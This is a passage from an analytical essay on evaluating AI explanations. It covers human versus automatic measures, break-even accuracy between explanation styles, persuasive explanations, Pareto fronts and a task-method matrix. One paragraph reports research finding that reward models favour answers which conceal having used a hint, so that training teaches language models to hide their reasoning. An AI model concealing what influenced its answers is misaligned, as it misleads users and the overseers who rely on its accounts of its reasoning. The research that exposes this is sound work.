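People rated seven real systems as more usable than the annotators' own choices. With five raters per system, some of these differences could easily be chance. The bottom two rows, for example, scored 0.83 and 0.86 for usability. But S2G-large's fall from fifth to twelfth place involves two automatic scores, so the small number of raters cannot explain it. FE2H on ALBERT was still the best real system on all three criteria.

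Combining automatic measures does not necessarily predict people's ratings better. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that automatic measures of counterfactuals were only weakly related to people's ratings, and that the relationship depended heavily on the dataset. Statistical models that predicted the ratings from several measures often got worse as the researchers added more measures.

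Measures taken from people can also conflict. In the chess experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people played better after real explanations than after placebos, but their survey answers did not differ significantly between real explanations, placebos and no explanation. A researcher who used only the survey might have concluded that the real explanations were worthless.

Researchers can drop a bad measure, but disagreement between measures is harder to resolve when people want two things for their own sake, such as accurate decisions and a fair chance to contest them. A bank that cares only about accurate decisions might ignore whether its loan officers like an explanation. Schuff and colleagues object that people will not use an explanation they dislike, even if it would help them. That is a good reason to care about ratings, but the bank still does not need a second score. It could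 offer the explanation to half of its officers and compare the accuracy of decisions in the two halves, including those by officers who never open it. The result would already reflect any harm from dislike.

### The better explanation can depend on the model

In the meal study, people who saw lists of ingredients were right 81% of the time when the AI was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. With similar examples, the figures were 78% and 63%. Write *p* for the share of the AI's recommendations that are right, and suppose that these rates stay fixed when *p* changes:

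accuracy with lists = 0.81*p* + 0.48(1 − *p*)

accuracy with examples = 0.78*p* + 0.63(1 − *p*)

The two are equal when 0.03*p* = 0.15(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.15/0.18, or about 83%. Examples are better when the AI's accuracy is below that point, and lists are better when it is above. The AI in the study was right 75% of the time, which puts examples ahead by 1.5 percentage points. If it were right 95% of the time, lists would be ahead by 2.1 points, so improving the AI could reverse the ranking even if neither explanation changed.

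The 83% break-even point is uncertain because the difference between 81% and 78% was not statistically significant. If lists had no advantage when the AI was right, examples would be better with any AI that makes mistakes. If the advantage were 6 points, the break-even point would fall to 71%, and lists would have been better in the study. The rates might also change, because people may stop checking an AI that is rarely wrong.

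The harm done by each kind of mistake also matters. If accepting a wrong recommendation did four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even point would rise to about 95%. A hospital and a recipe website could therefore have good reason to choose differently, even if they used the same AI with the same explanations.

Quality also depends on the user. Schuff and colleagues give the trivial example of a perfect explanation in Spanish, which is useless to someone who reads only English. However, they think researchers can assess quality objectively within a group of similar people. An explanation therefore can't have a single score that applies to all users and tasks, but it can have a score for a particular model, group of users and purpose.

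### Measuring changes how people attend

Asking people to predict the AI's answers, or to think aloud, probably made them study explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. Smaller details matter too. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment in which the words people marked as justifying an answer depended heavily on whether the screen let them mark several words at once.

This is a serious problem for laboratory studies, but a bank can avoid much of it by comparing the decisions its officers already record. Understanding is harder to measure without drawing attention to the explanation, because researchers usually have to ask people what they understood. A surprise test at the end would at least leave the earlier decisions unaffected.

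### Rewarding explanations for being persuasive

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A *descriptive* explanation matches the model as closely as its form allows. A *persuasive* explanation gives up some of that accuracy to suit the user's knowledge, preferences or mental limits. Persuasive explanations include harmless simplifications, such as cutting a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that people can read it. They also include telling a loan officer who expects a model to rely on income that it does, when it mostly relies on postcodes.

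Herman worries that testing explanations on people favours persuasive ones, even if nobody intends it. People trust models more and understand them better when the models match their expectations. Researchers publish the methods that score best with people, and others then copy those methods. Over time, explanations may match people's expectations more closely but describe the models less accurately.

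One of Herman's remedies is to build the explanation in two steps. The researcher first makes it as faithful as possible and then adapts it to the user, so that anyone can check how much accuracy the second step cost. The other is to put the user's expectations into the formula that the explanation method minimises:

error = Σ (model's output − explanation's output)² + *C* × Σ (user's expectation − explanation's output)²

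*C* runs from 0 to 1 and represents how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 90% risk of default, and the loan officer expects 50%. With *C* = 0 the best explanation implies a 90% risk, and with *C* = 1 it implies 70%. This distortion is large, but the researcher can see it and remove it by setting *C* to 0. Herman concedes that finding out what users believe is expensive, and that anything left out of the formula can still bias the explanation.

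Language models provide more direct evidence. Developers often train them with a *reward model*, which scores answers according to people's preferences. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) studied cases where a model had access to a useful hint but was discouraged from using it. On average, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that did not admit to using the hint. Training on those scores teaches the language model to hide part of its reasoning. Telling the reward model what had influenced the answer made its scores more appropriate.

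Schuff and colleagues looked for a similar effect in HotpotQA. Over about three years of submissions, the correlation between joint-F1 and people's ratings fell from moderately positive to low or negative. They see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. But they had human ratings for only ten real systems, and each correlation covered only the systems submitted within a twelve-month period, so the trend could be noise.

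The argument applies most clearly to ratings. It applies less to prediction tests, because flattery does not help anyone predict a model's output. It still applies in part to decision tests, since even random highlights improved people's accuracy in the hotel-review experiment by making them follow the model more.

### Keeping several scores

Schuff and colleagues propose reporting several scores without averaging them, and ranking systems by *Pareto fronts*. A system belongs to the first front if no other system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The second front contains the systems that meet this condition once the first front is removed, and so on.

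In the meal study, people were more accurate with lists when the AI was right and with examples when it was wrong, so both styles belong to the first front. A third style that scored 75% when the AI was right and 45% when it was wrong would belong to the second front, because lists and examples both beat it on both scores. Sorting styles into fronts doesn't require deciding how much weight to give each kind of accuracy.

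Ranking systems this way produces many ties. When Schuff and colleagues ranked their 15 systems on six measures taken from people, eight tied for first place. These included six of the ten real systems, one of which was only 63rd in the original competition, and an artificial system that gave random answers with the correct supporting sentences. Nobody should use that artificial system, but a system can tie for first place by doing well on a single measure.

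Ties for first place become more common as the number of measures grows. If the measures were unrelated, about three of 15 systems would share first place on average with two measures, and about 13 would with six. Schuff and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend adding measures only when there are enough systems to compare. They also accept that a developer could reach the first Pareto front by optimising one score. Pareto fronts help discard clearly inferior explanations, but a bank that has to pick one of eight still needs to decide which measures matter most to it.

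### A matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a table of real tasks and explanation methods, and were more hopeful that general lessons would emerge from it. One cell might show how much a decision tree with fewer than four levels helped American doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30.

A program would then look for a few hidden factors that account for the whole matrix, much as a film service predicts ratings from a few dimensions of taste. Each task *i* gets a number *t* for each factor *k*, and each method *j* gets a number *m*:

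predicted performance = Σ over *k* of *t*ᵢₖ × *m*ⱼₖ

Suppose the two factors are speed and completeness. A bedside decision has the values (0.8, 0.1) and an audit has (0.1, 0.8), while a short rule list has (0.9, 0.2) and a large tree has (0.2, 0.9). The rule list would score 0.74 at the bedside and 0.25 in the audit, and the tree would score 0.25 at the bedside and 0.74 in the audit. Researchers could use the factors to predict how a method would do on a new task without running another full set of experiments.

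A single score would work if one factor were enough to account for the matrix and every task had a positive value for it. All tasks would then rank the methods in the same order, and each method's value on that factor would be its score. With two or more factors, the order can change from task to task. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected several factors, including the time available, the user's expertise, and whether the user wants to understand one decision or the whole model.

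No one appears to have built the matrix. It would need collections of real tasks and experts willing to do them. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest, for example, a set of lending cases in which the explanation helps a lawyer look for discrimination. Even a small matrix, with ten tasks, ten methods and a control group for each task, would need about 43,000 participants to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Crowd workers at $5 each would cost roughly $216,000, which is not much for a whole field, but 43,000 doctors, lawyers and fraud analysts would be far harder to find.

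The cells of the matrix also have to be reliable. Amarasinghe and colleagues got results that differed from those of an earlier fraud study, and concluded that design choices that seem trivial can be misleading. Filling the matrix from published papers would not solve this. Herman warns that the factors would be biased unless tasks, methods and measures were all evenly represented.

In Lage and colleagues' experiments with rules about aliens, the same kinds of complexity mattered most in all three tasks and in both the food and the medical versions. The researchers suggest that explanations may share some design principles. This is encouraging, but they deliberately gave the two versions the same logical structure, so the agreement is weak evidence that the pattern would hold in a real hospital and a real bank. They also tested only one form of explanation.

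### One number for one decision

The decision-theoretic approach of Hullman and colleagues produces a single number for how much an explanation improves people's decisions, once the researcher fixes the task and the utility. In the break-even calculation, which is a simple case, the bank can work out which explanation is better if it knows how often its AI is right and what each mistake costs.

A score requires known right answers, data and agreement on how to score mistakes. These are often available for lending and medical decisions, but less often for contesting a decision or learning something new.

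The number also describes the effect on particular users, which can differ from what the explanation makes possible. In the audit experiment with a simulated auditor, showing more than the three most important features added no useful information to the explanations. But the auditor's gain in accuracy rose from 2 points with three features to 4 points with five. A researcher who scored only the information would have seen no reason to show more than three features.

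### What more money would not settle

More money would solve much of the difficulty. Researchers could recruit more experts, repeat studies, follow decisions at work for months, fill at least part of the matrix, and measure the break-even point in the meal study precisely. But if lists really are better when the AI is right, there would still be a break-even point, and neither style would be better for every AI, however much data researchers collected.

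Conflicts of interest would also remain, such as between rejected job applicants and the employer whose test they want explained. Somebody has to decide how much each side's interest counts, and using a single score only hides that judgement in the weights.

Researchers can usually test people's understanding on enough cases to judge it confidently for a particular use, even though they can never test every possible input.

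### Foundations before more methods

In a 2026 position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, with researchers inventing methods first and deciding later, if at all, what the methods are for. Of the 617 papers they surveyed, 77% proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

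Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, yet about three-quarters said the methods had helped moderately or significantly. The sample is small, and people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer, as the team acknowledges.

One proposal is for researchers to define the problem, state which properties the explanation needs, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test the explanation in its intended use. The proposal rejects a single universal benchmark. Researchers would choose one task and check whether an automatic measure predicts how well people do that task with the explanation. If it does, they could use the measure for that task between more expensive human studies. They would test whether a measure such as stability is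 useful for each task rather than assume that it is.

This approach is more modest than the matrix, which is used to look for factors that many tasks share. It also differs from Pareto fronts, which keep several scores separate but do not show that any of them matters. It is closest to the decision-theoretic approach, but it does not require a complete utility function and puts more emphasis on checking easily obtained measures against people's performance.

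Deep learning advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a good theory, but Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that it had a clear sign of progress in more accurate predictions, and that explanation research has no equivalent. Their argument is persuasive, but their own remedy depends on finding automatic measures that track human performance, and the existing ones have a poor record of matching even people's ratings. Schuff and colleagues add that researchers would have to recheck any successful measure periodically and for each new group of users.

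Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They would largely stop trying to win users' trust by explaining opaque models after the fact, and would instead have qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify the system if it performs well. Developers could still study the model's internal workings. For a medical test with a clear right answer, certification may well be more useful than a heat map. It is less suited to a lending model that is unfair in a way nobody has yet thought to test for. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this was one of the cases where people needed explanations.
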